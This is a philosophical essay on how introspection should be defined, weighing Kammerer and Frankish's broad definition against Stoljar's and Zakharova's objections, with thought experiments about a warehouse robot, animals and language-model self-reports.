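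Other experiments compare what a model can report about itself with what another model can work out about it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the results as mixed. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and each model's judgments matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

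*Don't Ask* (2026) studied models that rate their own states on a numerical scale. Altering a model's activations along directions associated with emotions changed its ratings as expected, so the ratings depended on something inside the model. But a rating was often more closely related to a different state than to the one the model was asked about. Larger models did no better within the range of sizes tested.

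Results can also depend on when in training a model is tested. Atkinson and colleagues found that their models learned to make certain decisions long before they could accurately report how they made them, and that accurate reports then appeared quite suddenly. Someone who tested the models earlier would have found that they could make the decisions but could not yet report accurately on how they did so.

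### Introspection without a report

Perez and Long imagine a parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain". Its statements are worthless as evidence, but it may well feel pain. Likewise, a bad report, or no report at all, does not show that a system is not introspecting.

People who cannot speak or write presumably still introspect. If a woman lost her speech to a stroke just after noticing her anger, a device that turned her eye movements into words would restore her ability to report, but she could introspect without the device. Lindsey allows that a language model could also introspect without showing it in its responses.

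Requiring only a readiness to report if one has the means would include the woman, but it might exclude animals that have never had a language. Researchers have tested whether apes, monkeys, dolphins, rats and pigeons avoid bets when they are uncertain. There is a serious dispute about whether these animals represent their own uncertainty or merely respond to difficult situations. If introspection required a readiness to report, we could settle that dispute by pointing out that the animals can't talk, but that wouldn't show whether they represent their own uncertainty.

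Reports are therefore evidence of introspection, not part of it. Researchers still have a good practical reason to study introspection mainly in systems that can report it. Animals cannot follow spoken instructions, so experimenters have to train them on a task and then interpret their behaviour. Kammerer and Frankish think that explanations of that behaviour that do not involve introspection will usually remain plausible. A person or a language model can say which state they are reporting, and researchers can sometimes compare the answer with an independent measurement.

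Researchers can also look for self-representations directly in a language model's activations. But a pattern that correlates with uncertainty might be either the uncertainty itself or a representation of it. If the pattern also affects what the model says about its uncertainty, researchers have at least some reason to think it is a representation.

Failures are hard to interpret when experiments rely on self-reports. If a model cannot report its state, it may have no representation of that state, or have one that does not influence its reports. A successful experiment can therefore be good evidence that a system introspects, but an unsuccessful one is much weaker evidence that it does not.

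## A deliberately broad definition of introspection

A general definition of introspection shouldn't depend on reports, because a system might introspect without ever reporting it. Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition does depend on reports, but Kammerer and Frankish offer one that doesn't. On their account, a system introspects when one of its processes represents its current mental states and makes that information available for "online behavioural control", meaning control of what the system is doing now.

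### What the conditions require

The target condition covers beliefs, desires, sensations, emotions and moods. It also covers similar states that psychologists and roboticists posit, and states that people may one day attribute to AI systems or aliens. If a robot has a state that does for it roughly what fear does for a rabbit, that state can be a target. Kammerer and Frankish don't say how similar the states have to be.

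"Current" also has a broad meaning in this definition. Someone who has wanted to visit Japan for ten years still has that desire while filling in a tax return, so it counts as current even though it is inactive. A thought about Montaigne from yesterday doesn't count, because it is over.

A system also doesn't have to represent its mental states *as* mental. Suppose a woman at a party thinks the man by the window looks bored, not knowing that he is a spy. Philosophers would say that her belief is about a spy *de re*, because the man is in fact a spy. It would be about a spy *de dicto* only if she thought of him as a spy. Kammerer and Frankish intend the target condition *de re*, so the states a system represents need only be mental in fact.

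This reading includes some unusual cases. In discussing possible forms of introspection, Kammerer and Frankish imagine people who cannot detect their own emotions directly. Instead, a process in each person's brain monitors their behaviour for signs of emotion. When someone raises their voice and other people look frightened, the process makes that person literally see red, and signs of sadness make them see blue. The person experiences only a colour, but it carries information about their anger and they can act on it. A de dicto condition would exclude this case unless the person also represented the anger as a mental state.

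The representation condition is just as broad. Kammerer and Frankish are neutral about what makes one state represent another. They include inner sense theories, transparency theories, and theories on which people learn about themselves by interpreting themselves as they interpret others. They are also willing to treat acquaintance as a limiting case. The woman who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror therefore seems to meet the definition, although few people would say that she had introspected. Kammerer and Frankish do mean to exclude scientists who study images of their own brains.

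Under this broad definition, introspection must give people information about their own minds that they can use. For example, a person who notices a strong temptation to start an argument can control it by leaving the room, and people can use what they know of their own feelings to decide what to tell others. The information only has to be available, so someone who meditates and never acts on what they notice is still introspecting.

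Kammerer and Frankish also assume that the information reaches the system as a whole and can shape its beliefs, though this is not in the wording of the definition. The assumption excludes many processes that might count as introspection on the wording alone. For example, one part of a person's brain may track another and adjust the person's movements accordingly, without the person being able to think about any of it.

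### Why Kammerer and Frankish want breadth

Both philosophers are *illusionists*, who think that phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality that experiences seem to have, is an illusion. They therefore take seriously the possibility that people are deeply mistaken about their own minds. A definition based on how self-knowledge seems to us could build in any such mistakes. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) similarly uses "conscious experience" for whatever needs explaining and leaves open whether it really involves phenomenal qualities.

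A broad definition also lets researchers compare theories that contradict one another. Inner sense and self-interpretation theories cannot both fully explain how people know their beliefs, but each might describe some possible mind. Bats use echolocation and sharks sense magnetic fields, so we know that perception can work differently from human vision. We have no such familiar examples for introspection, so we can easily assume that every mind must introspect as humans do. Comparing possible forms might show which features of human introspection are necessary and which are accidents of evolution.

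Kammerer and Frankish give most weight to preparing for unfamiliar minds. They compare their project to Bartlett and Wong's, who coined the word "lyfe" for a category that includes both life on Earth and "life as we don't know it". Bartlett and Wong think astrobiologists need such a category before they start searching, since otherwise they might look only for things that resemble life here. The comparison is a good reason to look beyond humans, but it doesn't settle how broad the definition of introspection should be, just as astrobiologists still have to decide whether a fire is an example of lyfe.

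Browning and Veit (2023), in *Studying Introspection in Animals and AIs*, point out a practical benefit of a broad definition. Many researchers doubt that animals introspect at all, but there is less reason to doubt that some animals have very simple forms of introspection, and researchers could then ask which forms an animal has. Browning and Veit cite experiments in which pigs learned to press a lever to indicate whether they felt anxious. The pigs did so whether the anxiety came from a drug, an unfamiliar object or the expectation of an electric shock.

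On the de re reading, a pig could meet the definition without having any concept of anxiety. But it would still have to represent the anxiety. A sceptic could say that the anxiety makes the pig press the lever without the pig representing it, just as it might make the pig squeal. A broad definition makes the claim about pigs more modest, but it doesn't remove this doubt.

The same problem arises for octopuses, which interest Kammerer and Frankish because any introspection they have probably evolved separately from ours. *Can We Use the Study of Introspection to Assess Decision-Making* (2023) suggests looking for behaviour that is less tightly linked to a stimulus than a reflex is, such as tending wounds. Such behaviour might show that an octopus has mental states, but an animal could have mental states without ever representing them.

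### Two devices for one robot

Kammerer and Frankish begin their investigation with a system they call a *minimal mind*. It has sensors, can act on its surroundings, and lives among other minds like itself. It has perceptions, beliefs and desires, but no introspection. They then ask, as an engineer might, what one could add to make it introspective.

Suppose a robot carries parcels around a warehouse with a dozen other robots. It has beliefs about where the shelves are and a desire to deliver its parcel. It also has a caution level between 0 and 100, which jumps after a near collision and then falls slowly. The higher the level, the more slowly the robot drives and the more often it brakes. The caution level is a crude analogue of fear, but nothing in the robot represents that level.

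One engineer runs a wire from the caution level to the part of the robot that stores its beliefs. Whenever the level is above 70, the wire adds the sentence "I am afraid". The robot can combine this belief with its others. If it also believes its parcel is urgent, it can conclude that it should hand the parcel to a calmer robot.

Another engineer doesn't change the caution level but installs a program that measures how often the robot brakes and how far other robots stay from it. When these signs of caution build up, the program tints the robot's camera image red. The robot has learned that deliveries usually run late when the image is red, so it too hands over urgent parcels.

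Both devices seem to meet the broad definition, but they make different mistakes.

| Situation | Wire | Tint |
|---|---|---|
| Caution at 90, robot driving | "I am afraid" | Red |
| Caution at 90, robot parked alone | "I am afraid" | No tint |
| Caution at 10, faulty brake keeps engaging | No sentence | Red |

The faulty brake also raises a difficulty for the definition. The tint carries information about braking as well as caution, so it is unclear why we should say that it represents caution. One answer is that the engineer installed it to track caution, which would make the red image a false alarm. Someone with a different theory of representation might say that the tint correctly represents frequent braking and never represents a mental state. Kammerer and Frankish leave the theory of representation open, so their definition doesn't determine which answer is right. The question is less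 pressing for the wire, because its output mentions fear.

### The map of possible forms

Kammerer and Frankish compare devices along three dimensions, though they say that there could be others, such as speed and accuracy.

*Directness* is how closely the representation depends on the state. A mercury thermometer represents temperature directly, while a weather app represents it indirectly, through a long series of steps. Likewise, the wire is direct and the tint is indirect.

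*Conceptuality* concerns the form of the output, which ranges from conceptual beliefs, such as "I am afraid," to nonconceptual raw sensations, such as a red image. A system can recombine the parts of a belief and use them in reasoning.

*Flexibility* is how much the rest of the system can change the way the device works. People can learn the social norms of a new country, but they can't stop seeing most visual illusions by learning how the illusions work. Both of the robot's devices are inflexible. If the robot could learn to produce new shades for new patterns of behaviour, the second device would become more flexible.

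This lets Kammerer and Frankish place existing theories in one space and look for gaps. No theory of human introspection on their map falls in the region of the tint, which is close to their example of people who see red. Another gap is a direct, nonconceptual inner sense that a person could reshape through training. They suggest that some forms of meditation may come close to it.

Each device also has a *repertoire*, which consists of the distinctions it draws between mental states and the ways it characterises them. A device can distinguish two states without characterising either. It can also characterise them wrongly, and Kammerer and Frankish think some such errors might be useful.

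Human introspection seems to distinguish perceiving from thinking, and to represent many states as being about something. Other forms of introspection could be very different. A computer can easily track how much memory it is using, but people can't introspect how much energy their mental arithmetic uses. Kammerer and Frankish also imagine a "controller", which represents its internal states only as abilities. You might introspect a belief that your PIN is 3336, but a controller would notice only that it could withdraw money.

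Finally, a system's devices can be more or less unified. If the parcel robot had both the wire and the tint, an engineer could add a component that compared their outputs before the robot acted. The robot's introspection would be less unified if each device influenced it separately. This can be an advantage, because an intruder who fixed the wire's reading at zero would not affect the tint. Kammerer and Frankish note that artificial systems open to attack may benefit from several independent monitors.

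They summarise a possible form of introspection as u{DᵢRⱼ, Dᵢ′Rⱼ′, …}. Each D is a device, the R next to it is that device's repertoire, and u is the degree of unity between the devices. The robot with both devices would be u{D₁R₁, D₂R₂}. They give no scale for measuring u and no rule for calculating it.

The notation also assumes that all the devices belong to one system. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, describe a mind, based on one in a science fiction novel, that is on the border between a single spread-out subject and a group of communicating individuals. If there is no fact about how many subjects there are, there may be no fact about whether some of the system's processes represent its "own" states.

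### Placing real models on the map

In *Models of introspection vs introspective devices*, Dołęga tested the three dimensions on two formal models. One is a pair of artificial neural networks. The first network judges whether a stimulus was present, and the second compares the first network's input with its output and bets high or low on whether the judgment was right. Dołęga found this model fairly easy to classify as indirect, conceptual and inflexible.

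The other model, proposed by Jorge Morales, was harder to classify. In this model, an experience produces an internal response, which is usually stronger for more intense experiences but also varies at random. The person then decides whether the response is strong enough to count as, say, pain. Dołęga notes that the model looks direct if we focus on the response and indirect if we focus on the decision, which probably involves inference. It is also unclear whether the decision characterises the experience or merely distinguishes it from others. The robot's wire raises a similar question, because the caution level reaches the wire directly but the sentence appears only when the level passes a threshold.

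Dołęga concludes that a formal model may fit several possible devices and so occupy a fuzzy region of the map. He doesn't think this threatens the map, and suggests adding dimensions such as reliability. Spener (2023), in *A Framework for Self-Representational Capacities?*, is more doubtful that such an ambitious map is feasible. Dołęga's results suggest that the map is at least useful for finding ambiguities in a theory, even if it can't tell us how far apart two theories are. Kammerer and Frankish called their map a first sketch, and later reprinted the proposal in *The Landscape of Introspection* (2025) with fifteen commentaries and a reply that revises and extends it.

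### Two arguments that the map is too large

Someone might argue that much of the map is impossible, whatever engineers build. Kammerer and Frankish consider two arguments of this kind. They call one the *argument from phenomenality*:

1. A system can introspect only if it has genuine mental states.
2. A system has genuine mental states only if it has phenomenally conscious states.
3. Introspection presents phenomenally conscious states to the creature that has them as they really are.
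4. So introspection presents any system that introspects with its phenomenally conscious states as they really are.

If the argument works, a system with only the wire or the tint could not introspect, since neither presents any conscious state as it really is. But many philosophers would reject the claim that genuine mental states require phenomenal consciousness. John Searle defended a connection between mind and consciousness, while illusionists think that people have beliefs and pains even though nothing is phenomenally conscious.

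The claim that introspection presents conscious states as they are is weaker still. It doesn't follow from believing in phenomenal consciousness. Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, accepts that phenomenal consciousness exists but thinks this doesn't require supposing that people are infallible about it. If he is right that people are often wrong about how much of their visual field is sharp, the claim is false.

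Kammerer and Frankish also think the argument relies on two senses of "introspection". If the third premise is about introspection that involves representations a system can use, then every conscious creature would need such representations, and a newborn baby without them could not feel pain. Most people would not accept this. If the premise is instead about some immediate awareness that comes with having an experience, it is more plausible, but we learn nothing from the argument about the representations that Kammerer and Frankish want to study.

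A defender could revise the premise to say only that when a creature introspects its conscious states, it represents them as they really are. This has no awkward consequence for babies, but it is a strong claim, and evidence of introspective error counts directly against it.

The *argument from transcendental subjectivity* draws on Immanuel Kant's claim that a person must be able to attach "I think" to any of their representations:

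1. A system can introspect only if it has genuine mental states.
2. A system has genuine mental states only if it can judge "These are my thoughts".
3. To make that judgment, a system needs the concept of self and the concept of thought.
4. So any system that introspects has an introspective repertoire that includes both concepts.

Kammerer and Frankish say that this would rule out all nonconceptual devices, but strictly it would rule out only systems whose devices are all nonconceptual. A robot that could judge "These are my thoughts" might also have a red tint, and the argument allows the tint to be a form of introspection.

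The second premise is also open to doubt, because a creature may need information about itself without needing a concept of itself. *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?* argues that this is true of perception. When you see a cup within reach, your experience contains information about where you are relative to the cup, but it does not represent you. *Self and Others* adds that the ability to represent oneself explicitly probably develops by degrees, and requires awareness that other subjects have their own perspectives. If so, many animals and young children may perceive and want things without being able to judge that any thought is theirs. A Kantian could deny that these are genuine mental states, but would need a reason other than the premise itself.

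### Can the critic just rename it?

Kammerer and Frankish think their reply works even if all the premises are true. If only conscious systems have genuine mental states, we could use "mental*" for states that are functionally similar to mental states but not phenomenal, and define "introspection*" as introspection whose targets are either mental or mental*. They introduce "mental**" and "introspection**" in the same way for the Kantian argument. They invite critics to read their paper with the new terms, and expect the inquiry to remain almost as interesting.

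This is a good reply to an objection about terminology. When astronomers reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet in 2006, they could keep studying its orbit. Likewise, even if the robot's caution level isn't really mental, engineers can still ask whether the wire or the tint tracks it better.

But changing the name also changes what researchers may conclude. If mental states require consciousness, a robot that introspects* may have no feelings, and its accurate reports of its caution level would not be evidence that it has any. Researchers would need a further argument to use research on introspection* to learn about experience.

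The reply is less convincing if the critic is making a claim about how minds work. *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge* discusses the philosopher Matthew Boyle's view that implicit self-awareness is part of the nature of human minds rather than an addition to them. On a view like this, a person without self-awareness couldn't have ordinary human beliefs, so a minimal mind would not be a human mind with one device missing. Robots could still have states similar enough to beliefs to be worth studying. But the similarity might be too slight for researchers to learn much about people by comparing them with robots, and that comparison was a main reason for the broad definition.

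Kammerer and Frankish suspect that other attempts to restrict introspection in advance would also turn out to be disputes about words. Using a different word would not answer Stoljar's objection, however. He allows them to use "introspection" as broadly as they like, but objects that the processes their definition covers have too little in common to study together.

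## The argument that the broad definition cannot support a science

Kammerer and Frankish want their broad definition to mark out a field of research. Stoljar argues that it cannot do this:

1. A research programme needs a class of things in which learning about some members tells us about others.
2. The processes that meet the broad definition do not form such a class.
3. Kammerer and Frankish add no further restriction that would pick out a better class.
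4. So they have not identified a research programme.

Stoljar likes the idea of studying minds unlike our own and thinks there are worthwhile projects close to this one. He objects only that the possible forms of introspection, on this definition, are too varied to study as a single topic.

### Tuesdays and restaurants

Stoljar compares the project to a "science of Tuesdays", a phrase he takes from the title of a book review by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Many things happen on Tuesdays, but studying a hundred of them, such as a wedding, a landslide and a bank robbery, would give a scientist no idea what the next one would be like.

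To argue that introspection has the same problem, he keeps the wording of the broad definition and changes only what the system represents. "Bistrospection" is a process by which a cognitive system represents local restaurants in a way that lets it use the information to control its current behaviour. He imagines two philosophers who want to study the possible forms of bistrospection in humans, animals, machines and aliens. They also read their definition de re, so a system only has to represent things that are in fact restaurants. Aliens who land outside an Indian restaurant and mistake it for a rival group's fuel store are therefore bistrospecting, and so is someone who searches for nearby restaurants on a phone. Both cases involve representation, which may be a natural class, but studying representation in general would be a different and much larger project.

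The parody works only if "own mental states" unifies the class no better than "local restaurants" does. Some other substitutions produce a good scientific topic. Substituting "faces" gives something close to face perception, which psychologists have studied for decades. They have found, for example, that turning a picture upside down makes a face much harder to recognise, and usually has a smaller effect on other objects. This finding generalises because human brains process faces in similar ways, but we can infer little from it about how a passport scanner or an alien would recognise a face. The broad definition covers all possible minds, so it can't rely on a shared human mechanism.

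### The scientist who studies herself

Kammerer and Frankish mean their definition to exclude a scientist who learns about her own mind by applying a theory to her behaviour or brain images. They reason that, "in the current state of technology", this method would not usually give her information she could use for online control.

Stoljar replies that the definition includes her anyway. Jonas Salk, who developed a polio vaccine, tested it on himself. He presumably used evidence to form beliefs about his own physical state and then acted on them. Someone could do the same with their own mental states, including unconscious ones. Suppose a lecturer knows from her records that she marks more harshly when she is irritated. She sees that this afternoon's marks are unusually low, concludes that she must be irritated without having noticed it, and stops marking. She has represented her own current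 mental state and used that information to control what she is doing, which is all the definition requires.

The state of technology doesn't help, because the project is about possible minds, some of which could have much faster instruments than ours. The word "usually" doesn't help either, since a definition also applies to unusual cases. And the broad definition counts lasting states as current, so even a slow method can be fast enough. If the lecturer needs six months to establish that she is biased against untidy handwriting, she will probably still have the bias by then, and she can correct for it in the next essay she marks.

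Some technology is already fast enough. Many smartwatches estimate their wearer's stress from changes in heart rate, and someone could take a break from an argument because their watch buzzed.

Kammerer and Frankish could accept that people introspect when they use a fast enough instrument. They suggest that engineers might one day build prostheses that add to people's introspective capacities. But then the scientist fails to introspect only because her scanner is slow. This position is consistent, but it leaves no difference in principle between noticing your anger and reading about it on a screen.

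They also propose studying the "interesting" regions of their map, which are those containing forms of introspection that efficiently provide information for control. This narrows the project, but they admit that a form efficient for one system might be useless to another, which makes it hard to generalise. Researchers of bistrospection could also concentrate on efficient ways of finding restaurants, but they would still need to explain why those ways belonged together. So the third premise seems to be true.

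### Does a research programme need a natural class?

The first premise doesn't specify how much we must be able to learn about some members of a class by studying others. If every member had to be a good guide to every other, psychologists could not have a science of memory. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards, H.M. could not form lasting memories of events. But when the psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star he could see only in a mirror, he got better at it over three days, though he never remembered practising. Memory for events is therefore a poor guide to memory for skills, and the philosopher Kourken Michaelian has argued that memory as a whole is not a natural kind. Psychologists nevertheless have a very successful research programme on memory.

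The requirement would be too weak if we only had to be able to learn about some members of a category by studying some others. Tuesdays could then support a science, because someone who watched the rubbish collection one Tuesday could predict the next Tuesday's.

The philosopher Richard Boyd offered an intermediate account, in which many natural kinds, especially in biology, are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying cause. Robins resemble one another because they share ancestors, interbreed and live in similar conditions. A robin can lack one of the typical properties and still be a robin, but a biologist who has studied a few robins has good reason to expect certain properties in the next one. Events that happen on Tuesdays have no similar cause keeping their properties together.

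Memory is a *functional* kind, defined by what it does. All memory systems store information and make it available later, so researchers can study how much each one holds and how quickly it loses information. They can say much more about particular types, such as human memory for events, where the same brain structures are involved. A functional kind can therefore support a research programme even if most of what researchers discover is about particular types within it.

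A class might be worth studying even if it isn't a natural kind. In the nineteenth century, chemical analysis showed that the stones people called jade were two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Nobody could have discovered this about jade without studying it.

Rudolf Carnap's account of *explication*, the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one, supports a similar point. Carnap wanted the new concept to be reasonably similar to the old one, exact, simple and, above all, fruitful, meaning that it helps us state many general truths. One of his examples was fish. Zoologists replaced the everyday concept, which had included whales, with a narrower one because the animals in the narrower class had more in common. However, they had to compare the animals to learn this. Kammerer and Frankish call theirs a "working definition", so they could reply that we should start with a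 broad class and use research to decide how to divide it.

This is a good reply to the first premise as it stands, but someone who wanted to study bistrospection could say the same. Researchers need some initial reason to expect a provisional class to be fruitful. The stones called jade looked and felt alike, and animals that live in water face many of the same problems. Defenders of the broad definition need a comparable reason to group all the processes it covers.

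### What self-monitoring systems have in common

The three dimensions that Kammerer and Frankish use to map introspection don't provide this reason, because these dimensions apply to all kinds of representation. That is why thermometers, weather apps and visual illusions could illustrate them. We could map bistrospection the same way, since seeing a restaurant is more direct than reading a review of it.

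Some of the imaginary creatures on the map also make introspection look less unified. A *neuralist* introspects its states as dopamine levels and patterns of firing neurons. A *phenomenalist* introspects each of its states as a basic feeling, as different from the others as red is from green, and can say nothing more about it. Even if we fully understood how the neuralist introspects, we might know almost nothing about how the phenomenalist does.

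However, a system that monitors itself faces some problems that it wouldn't face when looking for a restaurant. Monitoring can change the target state. For example, someone who notices that they are angry may calm down or become angrier. The target state can also interfere with the monitoring, and someone who is exhausted may be too tired to notice how tired they are. Researchers can look for both problems in any self-monitoring system, and a solution that works in one system might work in another.

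But these problems also arise in systems that nobody would call introspective. A phone's battery meter runs on the battery it measures, so it stops working when the battery is flat. The common feature of these cases is self-monitoring, a much wider class than introspection. To defend the broad definition, we would need to find something that monitors of mental states share and battery meters lack.

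Monitoring mental states may differ from other self-monitoring because states such as beliefs and desires are about something. A system that monitors them may have to represent a state that itself represents something else. Kammerer and Frankish cite Aaron Sloman, who has described significantly different ways for an artificial system to do this. The system may also need to distinguish states that represent how things are from states that represent how the system should make them. A robot that confused the two might treat its desire for a door to be open as evidence that the door was open. A battery meter has neither problem, but a system that monitored a mood, or the warehouse robot's caution level, could avoid both too. People also face both problems when they think about someone else's beliefs.

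Some evidence suggests that findings about one introspective system can apply to others, at least in research on confidence. The pair of neural networks that Dołęga discusses closely matches human performance in judging whether a stimulus is present and in betting on those judgments. *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) argues that methods from confidence research could help map introspection in humans, animals and AI, because these methods can separate introspective ability from a general tendency to give certain responses and from performance on the underlying task.

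But a shared method doesn't show that the systems form a natural class. Engineers developed *signal detection theory* for radar, psychologists adopted it to study vision, and Morales has applied it to introspection. The theory separates an observer's sensitivity (how well they can distinguish a signal from noise) from their criterion (how strong a response must be before they call it a signal). We could use the same two quantities to measure how well aliens distinguish restaurants from fuel stores. If confidence turned out to work similarly in people, monkeys and neural networks, that would be a real generalisation about confidence, but not about everything that meets the broad definition.

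The second premise therefore seems right about the class as a whole. Researchers can probably generalise about self-monitoring, a wider category, and about confidence, a narrower one, but nobody has yet given a good reason to expect many generalisations about exactly the processes the broad definition covers.

### Self-regulation without introspection

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that defining introspection by self-monitoring and control fails to capture it. She directs this argument at both the broad and lightweight definitions, which she treats as versions of one account. Our bodies regulate themselves without any introspection, for example by sweating. She also imagines a smart heating system. Thermostats in every room communicate with one another and send updates to the owner's phone, and an AI assistant uses the owner's sleep patterns to choose the best temperature for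 the night. The system monitors its own states, reports them and uses them to control what it does, but nobody would say that it introspects.

The broad definition seems to exclude these examples, because thermostat readings aren't mental states, and neither is the body temperature that sweating regulates. Zakharova anticipates this reply and points out that, on the broad definition, a system doesn't have to represent its mental states as mental. A device that monitors a mental state could therefore work exactly like one that monitors a room. If the thermostat readings happened to correlate closely with someone's mental states, that person could "introspect" by checking the display.

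It doesn't follow that the heating system counts as introspecting under the broad definition. Two devices can work in the same way and still belong to different classes because they measure different things, as a doctor's thermometer and a cook's do. But the argument does support Stoljar's second premise. If the two monitors work in the same way, whatever we learn about how one works will be true of the other, even though only one of them monitors a mental state.

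The heating system is a bigger problem for the lightweight definition, which requires only accuracy and causation. Suppose the system reports its target temperature as 19 degrees. If the report is accurate and was caused by the setting, it meets both requirements. To exclude such reports, we would have to add that the reported state must be mental, or that only certain kinds of system can introspect.

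A revised version of *Missing the Subject* argues that if introspection in this sense is so common, it is unclear what we can infer from a language model's introspection about its other cognitive abilities or about whether it is conscious. The result could still be useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the model reports its settings accurately, but it would not be evidence of the things people usually associate with introspection.

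Zakharova also takes the example of the self-studying scientist to mean that inferences from one's own past behaviour should never count as introspection. Kammerer and Frankish can't intend this, because their definition explicitly covers self-interpretation. But the reading is understandable, since they distinguish the scientist from an ordinary self-interpreter only by saying that her method is too slow.

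### Stoljar's restricted definition

Stoljar thinks two additions to the broad definition would solve the problem. On his definition, a system introspects when it uses a *distinctive* process to represent its own current *conscious* mental states and can use the resulting information to control what it is doing.

A process is distinctive if it differs from the kinds of perception and inference we use to represent other people's conscious states. He uses "conscious" to mark whatever ordinary distinction nearly everyone, including illusionists, draws between conscious and unconscious states. He avoids "phenomenal" because, if illusionists are right, no system has phenomenal states, and there would be no accurate introspection to study.

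| Case | Broad definition | Restricted definition |
|---|---|---|
| A woman notices that she is angry | Included | Included if noticing is a distinctive process |
| She infers it from her face in a mirror | Included | Excluded |
| The lecturer infers irritation from her marks | Included | Excluded |
| A wire tells a robot its caution level | Included if the level is a mental state | Included only if the level is a conscious state |
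| A heating system monitors room temperatures | Excluded | Excluded |

The restricted definition excludes the self-studying scientist no matter how fast her scanner is, because she could use behavioural data and brain images to study anyone. It also leaves open whether people introspect at all. Gilbert Ryle denied that we have a distinctive way of knowing our own minds, and Stoljar suggests that Dretske may have denied it too. Stoljar doesn't see leaving this question open as an objection, because an engineer can still learn from the definition what an AI system would need to introspect, even if such a system would be hard to build.

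Researchers could still compare possible forms of introspection as well. Stoljar doubts that humans are acquainted with their experiences in the way acquaintance theorists suppose. But he can imagine a "Russellian mind", named after the philosopher Bertrand Russell, that is acquainted with its experiences in this way. If he is right about humans, that mind's introspection would take a different form from ours.

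It is less clear that the restricted definition passes Stoljar's own test. A process counts as distinctive merely by being unlike the ways we learn about other minds. Acquaintance and a robot's wire both qualify, but they may have almost nothing else in common. Stoljar shows that his definition excludes the scientist, but not that learning about some of the remaining processes would tell us about the others. His argument therefore supports having some restriction more than it supports these two restrictions.

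### Separating introspection from theory of mind

The restriction would also change how research on introspection relates to research on *theory of mind*, the body of information about how people think, feel and act that we use to interpret one another. Researchers already study whether theory of mind is innate or learned and which animals have it. Kammerer and Frankish think we should be able to learn something about introspection from this work, but point out that nobody agrees on how introspection and theory of mind are related. Introspection might just be theory of mind applied to oneself, or theory of mind might depend on introspection.

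On the restricted definition, introspection and theory of mind are separate subjects. Stoljar compares their relationship to the one between perception and theory of mind. We can ask what an animal perceives and, separately, what it understands about other minds, and then ask how the two interact. For example, its theory of mind might describe its own perception correctly, or influence the beliefs it forms from what it perceives. We could study how introspection and theory of mind affect each other in the same way, without treating either as a form of the other.

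On the broad definition, applying a theory of mind to yourself is a form of introspection, but applying the same theory to someone else is not. Stoljar thinks this can make researchers believe they have found a new form of introspection when they have only applied a familiar process to a new target. They could just as well call it "quatrospection" when someone applies a theory of mind to the 1970s pop star Suzi Quatro.

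Experiments suggest that chimpanzees can represent what others see and know. For a long time, the evidence suggested that they could not represent false beliefs, though Kammerer and Frankish cite more recent work suggesting that they sometimes can. Suppose some chimpanzees have a theory of mind that covers seeing and knowing but not false belief, and can apply it to themselves. Such a chimpanzee might represent that it sees a banana, but not that it could be wrong about where the banana is. This would be an unusual form of introspection on the broad definition, but a discovery about theory of mind on the restricted one.

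The separation creates a practical problem. Suppose Gopnik is right that we learn about our own minds in much the same way as we learn about other people's. Then the woman who noticed her anger during a phone call was using her theory of mind, and an experimenter who studied how she did it would not be studying introspection. The experimenter could not know this in advance if the experiment was designed to find out which process people use. The broad definition lets the experimenter call the topic introspection before knowing which process it is.

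## Restricting what is represented: conscious states, current states, states of a lasting subject

One way to narrow the broad definition is to limit which states can be targets of introspection. Stoljar would admit only conscious states. Most philosophers admit only current states. Zakharova argues that the target must belong to a subject who lasts long enough to have the state and then judge it.

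### Conscious states

Stoljar credits Wikipedia with restricting introspection to conscious mental states. This restriction fits the clear cases. The woman on the phone can introspect her anger, which is conscious, but nobody can introspect the unconscious steps by which the brain picks out the sounds of speech.

Stoljar restricts introspection to conscious states rather than phenomenal ones, so illusionists can use his definition too. Suppose a psychologist flashes the word "bread" on a screen for a few hundredths of a second and then covers it with a pattern. People may say they saw no word but still recognise "butter" slightly faster afterwards. If the word stays on the screen for a second, they can name it, remember it and think about it. An illusionist can call only the second perception conscious without supposing it has a special felt quality.

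But Stoljar doesn't say which distinction he means. If a state is conscious whenever a system can report it and reason with it, some states of language models may already qualify, though perhaps none do on a more demanding view.

Introspection and consciousness may also share a mechanism. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes one possibility, in which the brain keeps some representations in a common store, or "global workspace", and everything in the store is both conscious and available to introspection. Findings about introspecting pains would then probably apply to introspecting sounds, which is the kind of generalisation Stoljar wants. However, this is a hypothesis about human brains, and a robot or an alien might work quite differently.

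The restriction also raises a problem about beliefs. You believe that Paris is in France even when you are asleep, and Kammerer and Frankish count such a belief as a current state that you could introspect. A defender can reply that the belief becomes conscious when someone asks you about Paris, and that you introspect it then. But some philosophers think that beliefs are never conscious. In their view, a thought about Paris comes to mind, and the belief is the lasting state that the thought expresses. If they are right, the restriction implies that nobody ever introspects a belief.

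Stoljar's definition also excludes knowledge of unconscious attitudes, which may be a loss. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but can often guess what is there. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* imagines an "introspective blindsight", in which someone reliably guesses the answers to questions about their own mind without any experience of looking inward. Suppose this person can guess that they have a faint itch, which is conscious, and that they resent their brother, which is not. If one distinctive process produces both guesses, Stoljar's definition counts only the first as introspection. Yet a researcher who discovered how the person knew about the itch would also have discovered how they knew about the resentment.

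The consciousness restriction matters much more for AI than for humans. Among humans, it makes a difference mainly in unusual cases like this one, because Stoljar's other requirement, that introspection use a distinctive process, already excludes people who infer their unconscious attitudes from their behaviour.

### Introspection as evidence of consciousness

Nobody knows whether any AI system is conscious, so under the restricted definition nobody can say whether any AI system introspects. This is a problem for the many researchers who hope to learn about consciousness by studying introspection. Zakharova describes a common view that introspection is a basic source of evidence about consciousness and that all other measures ultimately depend on it. For example, researchers who look for signs of conscious vision in brain scans first need people to report what they saw.

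Suppose an experimenter discovers that a language model has a distinctive process for monitoring its own states. If only conscious states can be introspected, she can't call this process introspection until she has shown that the states are conscious. She therefore can't argue that they are conscious because the model introspects, since that would assume her conclusion.

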